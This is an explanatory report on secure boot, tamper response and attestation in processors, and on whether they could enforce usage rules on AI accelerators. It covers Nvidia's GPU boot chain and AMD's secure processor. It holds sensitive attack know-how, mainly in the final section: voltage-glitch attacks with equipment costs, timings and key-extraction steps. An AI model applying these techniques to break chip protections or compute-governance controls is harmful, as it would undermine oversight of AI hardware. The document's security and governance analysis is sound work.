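# Secure boot, tamper detection and self-destruction in processors, and their use in AI chips

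## What secure boot and tamper protection are for

Secure boot is a start-up procedure that allows a processor to run only approved firmware, the low-level software that loads first and controls the chip's basic functions. Tamper protection is a set of physical measures that make a chip hard to open, probe or alter and that reveal intrusions. In some devices, these measures also erase the chip's keys or destroy the chip when an intrusion occurs. Designers usually combine the two because the chip's holder might otherwise cut a wire to skip the firmware check, or run unapproved software without opening the case.

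Billions of devices contain some form of secure boot or tamper protection. Anderson (2020), in *Tamper Resistance*, a chapter of the textbook *Security Engineering*, lists bank cards, phone SIMs, pay-television cards, printer cartridges and the modules that protect PINs for banks. According to CNAS's *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), a working paper from a Washington think tank, similar hardware keeps unauthorised applications off the iPhone and helps prevent cheating in many video games. CNAS wants such mechanisms in AI accelerators too (processors built for AI calculations, such as data-centre GPUs), so that a chip could enforce limits on its own use or help others verify them. It concedes that makers of the commercial versions do not typically design them to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access to the hardware.

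An attacker who has the chip in hand is difficult to defend against. Barriers, sensors and alarms protect servers in a data centre, but not a chip that someone has bought, stolen or smuggled. Its holder can work on it for months and, if they ruin it, start again on another. CHIPS Alliance (2024), an industry group that publishes Caliptra, an open design for the security core of data-centre chips, assumes that an attacker in the supply chain has "essentially unlimited time" to extract the chip's keys by disturbing it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) add in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that chip security has mostly been developed to protect users from outsiders, whereas a chip that monitors or limits AI work must be secure against its own user.

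### Keeping a secret and keeping a rule

Tamper protection can keep a secret, such as the key in a bank card, or enforce a rule, such as that a prepaid phone card must count down as its owner makes calls. An attacker can break the rule without learning any secret. Early payphone cards drew the voltage for writing to their memory from the card reader, through a separate contact. Anderson recounts that cardholders covered this contact with sticky tape, which stopped the counter from going down and, on some cards, made calls unlimited.

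Erasing keys protects secrets very well. If a module wipes its key as soon as somebody cuts into the case, the attacker doesn't get the key, and the legitimate owner restores it from a backup. Erasure does much less to enforce a usage policy (a rule about who may use a chip, where or for what), because the attacker wants to use the chip, and an accelerator's matrix-multiplication circuits work without a key. A chip that has lost its key can no longer prove its identity, but this matters only if somebody later asks for proof. The designer therefore has to make the chip stop working when it loses its key.

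O'Gara and colleagues list several ways to disable a GPU: delete a key it needs to start, delete the calibration constants its input and output circuits need to work, blow internal fuses, or physically destroy the silicon. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for a sealed AI chip, makes wiping secrets the basic response and blowing a large number of microscopic fuses an option. Milder measures, such as deleting the start-up key, may be possible to bypass. The key matters only if the start-up code checks for it, and a holder who has already found a way to load other code may be able to remove that check.

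How strongly a chip must respond to tampering depends on whether the rule concerns past or future use. Petrie and Aarne (2025) write in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* that checking what a set of chips has done only requires that nobody could tamper with a large number of them unnoticed. A promise about what the chips will do next is worth little if the holder can openly break the seal and keep using them, so in that case the chip must disable itself before an attacker can get around the rule.

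The two aims overlap in one case, when a chip reports on its own use. The chip signs the report with a private key, and anyone who extracts that key can sign false reports, so enforcing the rule depends on keeping the key secret.

### How a chip checks its own firmware

Secure boot relies on hashes and digital signatures. A hash is a short fingerprint of data that changes if anyone alters the data. A digital signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce and that anyone with the matching public key can check. *Hardware Secure Boot*, a specification from the Open Compute Project, an industry body for shared data-centre designs, describes a generic boot sequence that uses both, and Caliptra gives some figures for it.

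1. In the factory, the manufacturer burns a hash of the firmware signer's public key into fuses, bits on the chip that can change only once. The public key is no secret; what matters is that nobody can exchange it. Storing a hash saves space. In Caliptra it takes 48 bytes, while one of the quantum-resistant public keys that the design supports takes 2,592.
2. At power-on the chip runs its boot ROM, the first code it executes, fixed at manufacture and impossible to update. The ROM copies the public key and the next piece of firmware from outside storage into memory inside the chip. It copies them before checking them, so that nobody can swap the firmware between the check and the moment it runs.
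3. The ROM hashes the public key it has just read and compares the result with the fuses. If they differ, the key belongs to a stranger, and the ROM turns to another boot source or a recovery procedure.
4. If they match, the ROM uses the key to check the signature on the firmware, which shows that the approved signer released exactly this code.
5. The ROM compares a version number inside the signed firmware with a counter in the fuses and refuses anything lower. Without this step an attacker could reinstall an old release with a known hole, since its signature stays valid for ever. Fuses burn in one direction only, so the counter cannot go back. Caliptra requires room for a count of at least 64, and its designers expect manufacturers to use the steps sparingly.
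6. The ROM starts the firmware, which checks the next stage in the same way, and so on up the chain.

The ROM and the fuses are the root of trust, meaning that the rest of the system relies on them but nothing checks them. A mistake in the ROM stays in every chip already sold.

Debug ports can undo the whole sequence. Engineers use them to find faults by reading memory and steering execution, and anyone else with access could do the same. Production chips therefore ship with these ports locked. CHIPS Alliance's *Reference ROM Specification* lists a 128-bit token for unlocking debug access in manufacturing among the fuse data, along with the key hash and the version numbers. A finished Caliptra chip clears its secrets before its debug port opens. The lock itself also needs protection. Anderson describes attackers who found the blown fuse that closed off the factory test mode on an older smartcard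 and bridged it.

Two requirements of the Open Compute Project fit poorly with usage policies. A failed check must leave the device recoverable, so ordinary secure boot stops well short of self-destruction. A buyer must also be able to take complete control of the device by replacing the manufacturer's keys with its own, and the manufacturer can't keep a master key. This is sensible for a cloud company that fears a compromised supplier, but it would defeat a rule meant to bind the owner, because the owner could install a new key and sign firmware that omits the rule. The specification also allows devices that require signatures from both the manufacturer and the customer, with neither able to override the other, and a usage policy would need at least this protection.

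### Measured boot and attestation

Secure boot blocks unapproved code before it runs, while measured boot only records a hash of each stage as it loads. The record becomes useful through attestation, in which the chip signs a statement of its identity and firmware that a remote party can check. That party then decides whether the firmware is acceptable, normally after the code has already run. Many chips use both secure boot and measured boot.

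In rough outline, the verifier in Caliptra's version sends the chip a random number it has never used before, and the chip signs that number with a key whose certificate lists the recorded hashes. Replaying an old answer fails because it contains the wrong number. At each stage, the chip derives a new key from a secret unique to the device and the hash of the next piece of code, so altered firmware ends up with a different key and a certificate that shows the change. The chip also keeps a cumulative record of updates since power-on, so an owner can't hide having run a forbidden version by switching back without a restart.

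Secure boot enforces a rule, and the Open Compute Project forbids using any local secret to authenticate a boot stage. An attacker therefore has no secret to steal and must make the chip accept code it should reject. Attestation does depend on a secret, a signing key that is meant to stay on the chip. An attacker who extracts the key can forge good reports for a machine running any software. Attestation also doesn't enforce anything itself, so an owner who never connects the chip to a verifier loses only what depends on a good report.

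### Evidence, detection and response

Tamper resistance only makes a physical attack harder, for example by casting a circuit in epoxy. Tamper evidence leaves a trace for a later inspection, like the foil under the cap of a medicine bottle. Tamper detection senses an intrusion while it happens or at the next start-up. Tamper response is what the device does next, as when a cash box sprays ink over the banknotes because a robber has forced it open. When the response is to erase keys and other secrets, engineers call it zeroisation.

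A single product range can contain all of these. Entrust's *Physical Security*, guidance for the company's sealed key-storage computers, describes one model with a holographic seal on the lid and switches that detect when the lid opens. Another model has sensors for abnormal temperature and voltage, and erases its unprotected secrets when they trip. The guidance also shows that these products are designed for a trusted customer. On the model with the lid switches, the customer can turn tamper detection off from a menu; the unit resets to its factory state, and authorised staff then reload the keys. That is reasonable when the secrets belong to the customer, but it would make no sense in a device meant to hold the customer to a rule.

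Erasure also requires power. If the battery in Entrust's sensor-equipped model fails, the erasure has to wait until mains power returns. O'Gara and colleagues raise the same concern about AI chips, which may spend weeks unpowered in a crate. They suggest backup batteries, continuous power during shipping, or enclosures whose physical structure supplies the key.

### Four kinds of physical attack

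Bus probing reads or alters the signals between components, such as a processor and its memory, sometimes through an interposer, a circuit placed in the line. Fault injection briefly disturbs a chip's voltage or clock, or exposes it to a pulse of light or a magnetic field, to make it compute wrongly at a chosen moment. Side-channel attacks infer secrets from measurements of a running chip, such as its power consumption, timing or radiation. In imaging and editing, the attacker opens the package, photographs or probes the circuit and, in the most expensive form, cuts and reroutes its wires with an ion beam.

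Secure boot is most exposed to fault injection because it depends on one comparison at one moment. Petrie and Aarne call a voltage glitch during the signature check the most common physical attack on it. Side channels are more of a threat to keys. Lee, Ashok and colleagues (2025) write in *Secure Machine Learning Hardware* that accelerators have some natural protection against side channels, because thousands of operations run in parallel and an observer often sees only their sum. They add that memory inside the processor's own package leaves no exposed bus to probe.

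The protection a device offers therefore depends heavily on its security boundary, the surface inside which it is meant to be safe. The boundary may enclose a chip, a board, a server tray or a whole rack. CHIPS Alliance treats fault injection and side-channel attacks as in scope for Caliptra, but excludes any attack that involves opening the package. It still asks for enough shielding over the fuses holding a chip's identity that physically reading them ruins the chip.

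Attackers can also get in without a physical attack. In the breaks of high-end security modules that Anderson has seen, attackers exploited flaws in the software and command interfaces without tampering with the casing.

### When an attack pays

No protection stops every attacker, so the useful measure is what a break costs. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, sets the standard for companies and non-state groups in one phrase: circumvention should be more expensive than compliance. An inequality makes this more exact. Let F be the one-off cost of finding an attack, c the cost of applying it to each chip, and v the gain from each chip. An attack on N chips pays when

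F + N·c < N·v

Dividing by N gives c + F/N < v. As the number of chips grows, the research cost per chip, F/N, falls, while the other cost per chip, c, stays the same. If c is larger than v, the attack isn't worthwhile for any number of chips. If c is smaller than v, the attack is worthwhile once N exceeds F/(v − c).

A class break is an attack that, once found, works cheaply on every device of the same model. The fixed cost of finding it, F, may be enormous, but the cost per device, c, is close to nothing. Suppose, for illustration, that F is $1 million and that freeing a chip from its rule is worth $10,000. A class break might then cost $100 a chip. Other attacks need laboratory work on each chip, say 120 hours on an ion-beam machine. Anderson puts the rental at about $100 an hour, so such an attack would cost $12,000 a chip before wages, more than freeing the chip is worth.

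| Attack | Cost per chip (c) | 10 chips: total cost against gain | 10,000 chips: total cost against gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class break | $100 | $1.001 million against $0.1 million: does not pay | $2 million against $100 million: pays |
| Laboratory work on each chip | $12,000 | $1.12 million against $0.1 million: does not pay | $121 million against $100 million: does not pay |

With these figures, the class break becomes profitable at 102 chips. The laboratory attack never does, but this result is sensitive to v. If v were $20,000 a chip, the attack would be profitable from 126 chips. Capacity would then be the obstacle, because one machine would need about 137 years to process 10,000 chips at 120 hours each. Ansari considers editing or probing thousands of individual chips economically implausible even for highly capable actors.

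Whether a break becomes a class break often depends on whether devices share the same secret. Pay-television cards often shared one key, so a pirate who opened a single card could make any number of copies, whereas a thief who breaks a bank card can steal only from that account. For data-centre chips, CHIPS Alliance treats any key built into the circuit design, and therefore common to all units, as having low value and soon none, because an attacker can destroy one chip to read the key without the loss being noticed.

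Defenders can try to change each term of the inequality in their favor. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes raising c by putting thousands of separate locks in each accelerator, which an attacker would have to bypass without damaging the chip. Varying the design raises F for an attacker who wants to reach every chip, because an attack on one design works on only a fraction of them. Pay-television companies made pirates pay F repeatedly. When forged cards appeared, the operator broadcast a command that switched legitimate cards to new keys or algorithms, and the forgeries stopped working until someone repeated the attack.

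Tamper response also raises c. If half of all attempts at the earlier class break, at $100 each, trigger a mechanism that destroys a $30,000 chip, each success costs on average two attempts and one ruined chip, or $30,200, and the attack is unprofitable at any scale. Tamper evidence adds the chance of discovery multiplied by the penalty. This amount is large for a company that could lose its licence, but may be zero for a government that has decided to break an agreement openly.

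States can also avoid c almost entirely by inserting a back door during design, packaging or manufacture, which then spreads through a whole production run before any customer receives the product. Ansari considers this the more serious danger from states.

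## How an Nvidia data-centre GPU starts up and proves what it runs

Nvidia's data-centre GPUs check their firmware at every start, and since the Hopper generation they can also prove to a remote party what they loaded. Nvidia added this ability for confidential computing, in which a customer rents a machine without having to trust the company that operates it. The customer's code and data stay in a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the hardware isolates from the operator. Hopper's main data-centre chip is the H100. The next generation was Blackwell, followed by Rubin.

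A Hopper GPU can't provide this protection alone. The customer's software runs in a confidential virtual machine, which is a simulated computer whose memory an Intel or AMD processor encrypts and shields from the operator. The GPU becomes an extension of that machine.

Confidential computing is relevant to usage policies because it already treats whoever runs the server as the attacker. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026), an outside study of the H100 by researchers at IBM and Ohio State University, assumes that the operator may control the operating system, reflash the GPU and pull it out of its slot. But confidential computing protects the customer, and a usage policy would have to bind the customer too.

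### From power-on to a running GPU

On some boards, the first chip to start is the CEC1736, a small Microchip controller that is separate from the GPU and serves as an external root of trust. A respondent whom Gu and colleagues identify as an Nvidia engineer described its job in a 2024 thread on Nvidia's developer forum, *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* The CEC1736 controls the flash memory that stores the board's firmware, supervises firmware updates, and authenticates the firmware of the next processor in the chain before that processor loads it.

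That next processor is the Foundation Security Processor (FSP), a small core inside the GPU. Its boot ROM checks the same firmware a second time, so an attacker who got past the external controller would still have to defeat this check. On a board without the controller, the FSP's check is the only one.

The host computer plays no part up to this point. The driver, the software through which the operating system controls the GPU, carries out the remaining steps. The Linux kernel documentation describes them in *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot*, and Gu and colleagues add detail from their own observations.

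1. The driver waits until the FSP has finished its own secure boot.
2. It takes two pieces of firmware from its installation package and places them in ordinary, unprotected memory. One is a short loader. The other, the resource manager, is the program that will run the GPU from then on.
3. It sends the FSP a message with the loader's address, a hash, a public key and a signature. The hash uses the SHA-384 algorithm, and the signature uses RSA with a key of about 3,000 bits.
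4. The FSP copies the loader, checks the signature and starts the loader on the GPU System Processor, or GSP, the core that handles the GPU's control tasks.
5. The loader copies the resource manager into the GPU's memory, authenticates it and starts it.

The driver runs on the host, where the owner can modify it, but it only delivers firmware and cannot approve it. The driver also delivers the public key, so the FSP must separately confirm that the key belongs to Nvidia. The kernel documentation doesn't describe this step. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, a company white paper (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025), states that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed, and that the hardware blocks changes to loaded firmware until the next reset.

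The last processor in the chain is SEC2, a security core that mainly serves confidential computing. According to Gu and colleagues, it sets up the protected region of the GPU's memory, decrypts data arriving from the customer's virtual machine, checks signed commands and wipes memory before someone else uses the GPU.

| Component | What it checks | Key or signature |
|---|---|---|
| CEC1736, on some boards | FSP firmware in flash memory | Nvidia's firmware signature |
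| FSP boot ROM | The same firmware again | Nvidia's firmware signature |
| FSP | The GSP's loader | RSA signature of about 3,000 bits, SHA-384 hash |
| GSP loader | The GSP's resource manager | Nvidia's firmware signature |
| SEC2 | Commands and data from the customer's virtual machine | Session keys agreed at start-up |

### What Nvidia keeps closed

Nvidia has changed which components handle these duties from one generation to the next. On Ampere, the generation before Hopper, the chain began in SEC2's boot ROM and the driver had to direct several stages. Hopper replaced all this with the single message to the FSP.

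The evidence on Blackwell conflicts. Gu and colleagues found code in Nvidia's driver that lets SEC2 start the GSP from Blackwell onwards, and they infer that Nvidia is concentrating early start-up duties in SEC2. But the kernel documentation describes a single boot path for Hopper and Blackwell, which uses the FSP and not SEC2. Hubbard's (2026) patch for the same open-source driver also boots both generations through the FSP. Both accounts may be right, since a chip can support a path that one driver never uses. However, a general shift of start-up duties to SEC2 remains an inference from driver code.

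The sources also disagree about which core signs attestation reports. Nvidia's patents point to SEC2, a 2023 company talk to the FSP, and the forum thread to a partition of the GSP. Gu and colleagues consider the difference between the FSP and SEC2 irrelevant to security because both lie inside the trusted boundary. That is fair for a cloud customer who has to trust the whole chip anyway, but the difference matters more to someone who wants to know how much code an attacker would have to get past to reach the signing key.

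Gu and colleagues had to reconstruct most of this indirectly. They added logging to the parts of the driver that Nvidia publishes, intercepted calls from the parts it doesn't, and compared the results with the patents. They could not examine the firmware inside the GPU or observe the GSP handing over to SEC2. When a user asked on Nvidia's forum how SEC2 and the GPU's copy engine divide encryption between them, the answer in *About CE and SEC2* was that these are internal names and "we do not document these further".

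Outsiders can't easily tell whether a secret design is weak. A government that relied on these GPUs to enforce a treaty or an export rule would have to trust Nvidia about much of the chain or negotiate access to the source code.

### What confidential mode hides from the operator

In ordinary operation, an administrator of the host can read and change the GPU's memory and its control registers, the small storage locations that hold settings and status. The administrator reaches them through address ranges on PCIe, the standard connection between CPU and GPU. Confidential mode turns on a firewall that blocks this access to the protected memory and most of the registers.

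Gu and colleagues tested the register part on an H100. They simulated a prying administrator with a program that read the 16-megabyte register window four bytes at a time (4,194,304 reads), first with confidential mode off and then with it on.

| Result of the read | Confidential mode off | Confidential mode on |
|---|---|---|
| A non-zero value | 7.94% | 0.02% |
| Zero | 11.81% | 99.78% |
| An error code | 80.25% | 0.19% |

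The share of locations returning a value fell from roughly one in 13 to one in 4,000. The firewall clearly blocks most of these reads, but 1,042 locations still returned values. Nvidia deliberately leaves some registers open so that operators can manage the hardware, but it hasn't published what they all do, and Gu and colleagues ask it to explain them. Their program only read the registers, so the scan doesn't show which ones an administrator could still write to.

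Nertney and Mandakolathur write that the mode also disables the debug port and the performance counters, which could reveal what a program is doing. It restricts the server's management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance, to basic information about the card's health.

Traffic between the virtual machine and the GPU is less well protected. At start-up the driver and the GSP agree on a master secret, from which they derive session keys for different kinds of traffic. Gu and colleagues counted 44 of these keys. They found that the contents of commands were encrypted but much of the bookkeeping data around them was readable. An operator could follow the activity and perhaps repeat, reorder or suppress some calls. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so it sends its job-completion signals unprotected. The findings, which the team reported to Nvidia, concern a customer's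 privacy and the correct order of its work. None of them lets the operator load unsigned firmware.

The operator chooses whether to turn on confidential mode. The setting is stored in a memory chip attached to the GPU and takes effect at the next reset. The kernel documentation lists it among the configuration "knobs" that software can change through the FSP without new firmware, alongside error correction and the links between GPUs. A usage policy stored as a setting of this kind would have to be locked so that the operator couldn't change it.

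### How the GPU proves its identity and firmware

Before sending secrets to a GPU, a customer should have more than the operator's promise that confidential mode is on. Attestation provides the evidence, and Gu and colleagues traced the process on the H100.

1. During manufacture, Nvidia burns a unique device identity key into the GPU's fuses and issues a certificate for it. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down*, a post about Blackwell, states that the fused private key never becomes visible to software, firmware or the host.
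2. At start-up, the GPU combines its fused secret with measurements of particular firmware to derive a second key, the attestation key. The device key signs a certificate for it. Different firmware produces a different attestation key, much as in Caliptra.
3. A verifier, a program inside the customer's virtual machine, collects a chain of five certificates. The GPU supplies the attestation and device identity certificates. The driver supplies the other three: one for the provisioner, which signs device certificates, one for the GPU model and Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier replaces the root with its own copy, so a corrupted driver can't slip in a false one.
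4. The verifier checks the signatures along the chain and asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the certificates.
5. It then requests the attestation report, which the GPU signs with the attestation key. The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a hash of a component such as a piece of firmware or a configuration, and it identifies the versions of the driver and the board's firmware.
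6. The verifier uses these version details to download matching files of reference values from Nvidia. The files carry their own signatures and certificate chain, which the verifier also checks.
7. It compares each measurement with the permitted values. A single mismatch means that the GPU isn't in the expected state. If everything matches, the user can switch the GPU to "ready" and start work.

Nvidia also offers a remote service that checks the GPU's report together with evidence from the CPU. In either case, the customer can withhold something valuable, such as the key that decrypts an AI model, until the machine passes the check.

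Customers can tell whether the firmware is acceptable only by comparing the report with reference values, because a genuine GPU can sign a genuine report about an old release with a known flaw. Nvidia decides which values count as good, runs the revocation server and owns the root certificate. For the external root-of-trust chips on its boards, Nvidia supports only its own attestation certificates.

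Nvidia's arrangement is far from meeting the Open Compute Project's requirement that buyers be able to replace the manufacturer's keys. Cloud companies might prefer more independence, but Nvidia's arrangement suits a usage policy better. It requires everyone to trust Nvidia, including governments that see the company as an arm of American policy.

Nvidia keeps some power over chips it has already sold because it can revoke their certificates. A GPU with a revoked certificate fails attestation with every verifier that checks for revocation, so its holder can no longer rent it out as a confidential machine. The GPU can still run computations in ordinary mode, which doesn't depend on passing attestation.

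### The attacks Nvidia claims to stop

The August 2025 edition of Nvidia's white paper sorts threats into those its confidential mode covers and those it doesn't.

| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Software attacks | Sophisticated physical attacks |
| Basic physical attacks | Denial of service |
| Software rollback | |
| Cryptographic attacks | |
| Data rollback and replay | |

"Basic" has a fairly concrete meaning here. Nertney and Mandakolathur's goal is to stop an interposer on PCIe or on the server's DDR memory from leaking data or code. A cheap memory-bus attack has since called that goal into question. Encryption engines in Nvidia's GPU protect PCIe traffic, while Nvidia relies on encryption from the CPU's maker, Intel or AMD, to protect the server's memory.

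The white paper is less precise about the upper limit. Gu and colleagues give examples of attacks beyond it, such as opening the chip package to probe its internal wiring or tapping the stacked memory in the same package as the GPU. They say such attacks are difficult and likely to ruin the chip. That may be enough to protect a cloud customer, since an operator who wants one customer's data has perhaps one chance while the data is there, but someone with a thousand smuggled GPUs can ruin some of them and keep trying.

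Nvidia and Gu and colleagues describe a chain of signatures, measurements and encryption. It has no step that detects an opened package and erases the device key in response. The GPU does discard its session keys when it resets or when the virtual machine shuts down, which protects the previous customer's data but leaves the GPU's identity intact.

Excluding denial of service is also reasonable for protecting privacy, because an operator who cuts the power learns nothing. But it leaves a gap in enforcing a usage policy, because a holder who doesn't want to be checked can disconnect the network or refuse to answer. An inspector would therefore have to treat a missing report as a possible violation, even though cables and power supplies also fail by accident.

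### From one GPU to a whole rack

The largest AI models need many GPUs working together, but Nvidia's first confidential-computing software supported only one GPU per virtual machine. A later mode for Hopper assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine, although traffic over NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between GPUs, remains unencrypted. Blackwell adds NVLink encryption and allows up to eight GPUs in one confidential virtual machine. Some governance papers from 2026 still describe multi-GPU use as unsupported, which is out of date for both generations.

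*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the speed of the same server, with eight B200 GPUs, in confidential and ordinary mode. With well-configured software, a large language model lost about 3% of its throughput on all eight GPUs and about 1.5% on four. Careless settings raised the loss to 30 to 40%. Training was 10 to 13% slower because the GPUs exchange more data, all of it encrypted. Asad and Grunseid assumed the security worked and tested only how much it slowed the server. Their results still weaken the objection that routine attestation would make AI chips uneconomic, though less for training models than for running them.

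Blackwell can also divide a server among several customers. According to *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), the operator of a B300 server can form confidential groups of one, two, four or eight GPUs that share the same NVLink switches. The customer can verify that each GPU is in confidential mode and that the part of the network visible to that GPU is healthy. The customer can't yet obtain attested evidence of the switch-management software, its configuration or the switches' routing tables. A rule limiting how many GPUs may work together would need this kind of evidence.

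Some of the surrounding hardware produces its own signed measurements. Nvidia's *Switch System Attestation View* describes a switch tray for its GB200 racks in which separate root-of-trust chips attest to the firmware of the management controller, the CPU, a programmable logic chip and the NVLink switches. The management controller gathers the results, and an outside verifier can fetch them over a maintenance network without involving customer software. These measurements identify the firmware on a switch but don't show which GPUs the switch connects.

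Rubin extends the protected area to the whole rack. The Vera Rubin NVL72 rack combines 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. It was introduced at the CES trade show in 2026, according to VentureBeat, and Nvidia lists it as in full production. Nvidia describes the rack as a single trusted execution environment, with encrypted connections between CPUs and GPUs, among the GPUs and to other devices. Nvidia's Vera CPU supports confidential computing, which its predecessor Grace did not, so protection on the CPU side no longer requires an Intel or AMD processor. Attestation covers the CPUs, GPUs, network cards, firmware, drivers and running workload.

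Nvidia also offers cached attestation results and a fully offline form of attestation for sites without internet access. Both would help an inspector at a secretive facility, although a cached result can't show whether Nvidia has since revoked a certificate.

Valid reports from 72 GPUs don't prove that all 72 are in the same rack, because an operator might relay a report from a genuine GPU elsewhere or substitute one component for another. In the summary of a June 2026 conference talk, Nvidia engineers Nertney and Gilson (2026) listed preventing relay and substitution attacks among the unsolved problems. They also mentioned inconsistent implementations across the industry and gaps in the standards for attestation policies.

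### Caliptra and Google's TPUs

Caliptra does much the same job as Nvidia's security cores, but its design is public. *Mjolnir* (2026), a paper on using AI agents to find flaws in root-of-trust hardware and firmware, describes Caliptra's three boot stages: a fixed ROM, the first replaceable code and a runtime program. The runtime accepts more than 100 commands from the rest of the chip and must check that the sender is allowed to issue each one. Version 2.0 covers more of the start-up process because it adds a control unit that starts firmware recovery and receives updates for the surrounding chip.

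Outsiders can read and test this code without having to piece together how it works, as Gu and colleagues did. Publishing the code doesn't remove its flaws, and with a hundred commands there could be many. But a foreign government could at least examine the design, though it would still have to confirm separately that the chip it bought matches the published version.

*Unleashing OpenTitan's Potential* reported in 2024 that Caliptra had a public specification but no available implementation. Firmware now exists. It is unclear which accelerators on sale contain Caliptra, because buyers can't see a block inside a larger chip unless the manufacturer discloses it. The start-up chain of TPUs, Google's own accelerators, is unclear for the same reason. OpenTitan, another open root of trust, was inspired by Google's Titan M security chip, but that connection doesn't show what a TPU checks when it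 starts.

### What the chain can enforce today

Nvidia already controls which firmware its GPUs run, and this control is the strongest foundation for a usage policy in current hardware. For example, the company could add a rule to the GSP's resource manager and then sign only releases that include it. The resource manager comes with the driver, so the change wouldn't require opening a server or rewriting the board's flash memory.

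The owner still decides when to update, so a GPU running an older release can keep running it. Nvidia lists rollback among the threats it covers, but rollback protection helps only after a chip has received the newer version and raised the minimum version it will accept. To get the update onto GPUs already in use, Nvidia would have to make the new driver hard to do without, perhaps because new AI software requires it. The rule would be easier to enforce on chips that left the factory with it in place.

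A passing attestation result shows that a genuine Nvidia GPU started with approved firmware and settings. The exchange typically happens once, at start-up, according to Nvidia's post on Blackwell, so it doesn't record how long the GPU ran afterwards or how much computation it performed. Rubin's measurements of the workload could identify an approved program if someone had already decided which programs to approve. Other software can add information to the exchange, as Nvidia's location checks do.

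A regulator could use such reports for enforcement by making something the GPU's holder needs depend on them, just as cloud customers withhold a model's decryption key until the GPU passes. This would work on a company that wants a licence, technical support or access to somebody else's model. A smuggler with its own model and an older driver needs none of these and can run the GPU in ordinary mode without sending anyone a report.

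## Faults and microscopes against secure boot: AMD's security processor and the Raspberry Pi RP2350

Nvidia controls its GPUs' firmware only as long as each chip checks signatures correctly. Each check ends in a comparison, after which the program either continues or stops. An attacker who causes a fault at that moment can make the processor skip the instruction that would stop it, or compare the wrong data, so that the chip runs code it should have rejected. A longer key doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to forge a signature.

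Raspberry Pi's white paper *Understanding RP2350's security features* (2025) adds extreme heat and cold to the voltage, clock, light and magnetic disturbances described earlier. An attacker usually needs many attempts to hit the right instruction, but software has many possible targets. In simulations described in Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025), 20 lines of code often had about 20 weak spots.

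### How a $42 kit defeated AMD's boot ROM

AMD's server processors contain a small separate core, the AMD Secure Processor, which manages the encryption of confidential virtual machines. Buhren and Krachenfels (2021), in *One Glitch to Rule Them All*, took control of this core on all three generations of AMD server chips that then offered such machines: Zen 1, Zen 2 and Zen 3. The core started up in this order:

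1. It ran its boot ROM.
2. The ROM copied a public key from a flash memory chip on the motherboard, hashed it and compared the result with hashes stored in the ROM itself.
3. If they matched, the ROM loaded the core's operating system from the same flash chip and used the key to check its signature.
4. The operating system loaded and checked the firmware that manages the confidential virtual machines.

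The attack targeted the second step. The researchers replaced AMD's public key in the flash chip with their own and signed their own software with the matching private key. The hash comparison should have rejected the new key, but a brief voltage drop during the comparison made the ROM accept it. The ROM then used that key to check the signature on the researchers' software, so the check passed.

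The equipment was a controller board for about $30 and a flash programmer for about $12, and the controller was small enough to hide inside a server. The first success on each processor took less than six hours. Once the researchers had found the right timing, the average time to success ranged from 13.5 minutes on Zen 1 to 46.5 minutes on Zen 3, with no human involvement.

The kit was cheap partly because the processor took its power from a regulator on the motherboard that accepted commands over exposed wires. The researchers soldered on two wires and sent their own commands. AMD could have required the regulator to authenticate commands, but Buhren and Krachenfels doubt that this would help, since an attacker could replace the regulator. The chip also allowed unlimited attempts. On Zen 3, only about one attempt in 775 succeeded, but after each failure the kit reset the processor and tried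 again, making more than 1,100 attempts an hour.

With their own code running on the core, the researchers could read the secrets from which each processor derives its attestation keys. They couldn't read the root key that protects AMD's encrypted Zen 3 firmware, but they could decrypt the firmware by making the core use that key.

An attacker could exploit this access in two ways. The first is to install altered firmware on the server that runs the customer's virtual machine. The researchers did this on Zen 2, with firmware that ignored the customer's ban on debugging and would decrypt the virtual machine's memory on request. The customer's attestation check would still pass, because it measured the virtual machine, not the firmware.

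The other way needs no access to the victim's server. The attacker buys any suitable AMD processor, extracts its attestation key at home and uses the key to sign false reports for a machine somewhere else. Guards and cameras at the data centre can't prevent this. Confidential GPUs are also exposed, because a break in the CPU can reveal the customer's data even when the GPU works correctly.

### Why newer firmware didn't make the stolen keys useless

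AMD had anticipated that keys might leak. On Zen 3 it tied the attestation key to the version numbers of the firmware, so that customers could refuse keys from old versions after an update. For a single version number v between 0 and 255, the chip starts with a secret s₂₅₅, derived from its fuses, and applies a hash function H to it 255 − v times:

s_v = H^(255 − v)(s₂₅₅)

Firmware with version number 3 therefore receives s₃. It can hash s₃ once more to get s₂, which lets a server present itself as an older version for compatibility, but it can't get s₄ because reversing the hash is infeasible. AMD's full scheme chains eight such numbers together.

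However, the version number was a field in the firmware's header, which the researchers had written. When they set it to 255, the ROM applied no hashes, and they obtained secrets from which they could calculate the key for every possible version, including those AMD hadn't released yet.

Buhren and Krachenfels propose deriving the key from a hash of the firmware itself instead of its version number, much as Caliptra and Nvidia's H100 do, so that malicious code would receive a key that matches no valid certificate. But every update would then change the key, even one that only fixes a typing error, and a server could no longer derive the keys of older versions.

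AMD acknowledged the findings but gave the researchers no official statement. It couldn't correct the boot ROM in processors it had already sold. An update stored in flash doesn't help because it runs only after the ROM has selected what to load, and by then the attacker's code may have replaced the update.

Nvidia had a similar failure in the same period. Bittner, Krachenfels and colleagues (2021), in *The Forgotten Threat of Voltage Glitching*, used a voltage fault to bypass all the boot security on the Tegra X2, an Nvidia chip found in Tesla's Autopilot and in Mercedes-Benz infotainment systems. They re-enabled a bootloader that was meant to stay disabled and extracted decryption keys for later boot stages. Nvidia had by then applied for a patent on a detector in which circuits on separate power supplies monitor one another for glitches. Buhren and Krachenfels call the idea promising but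 warn that some glitches might still go unnoticed. The patent application does not show which products contain the circuit.

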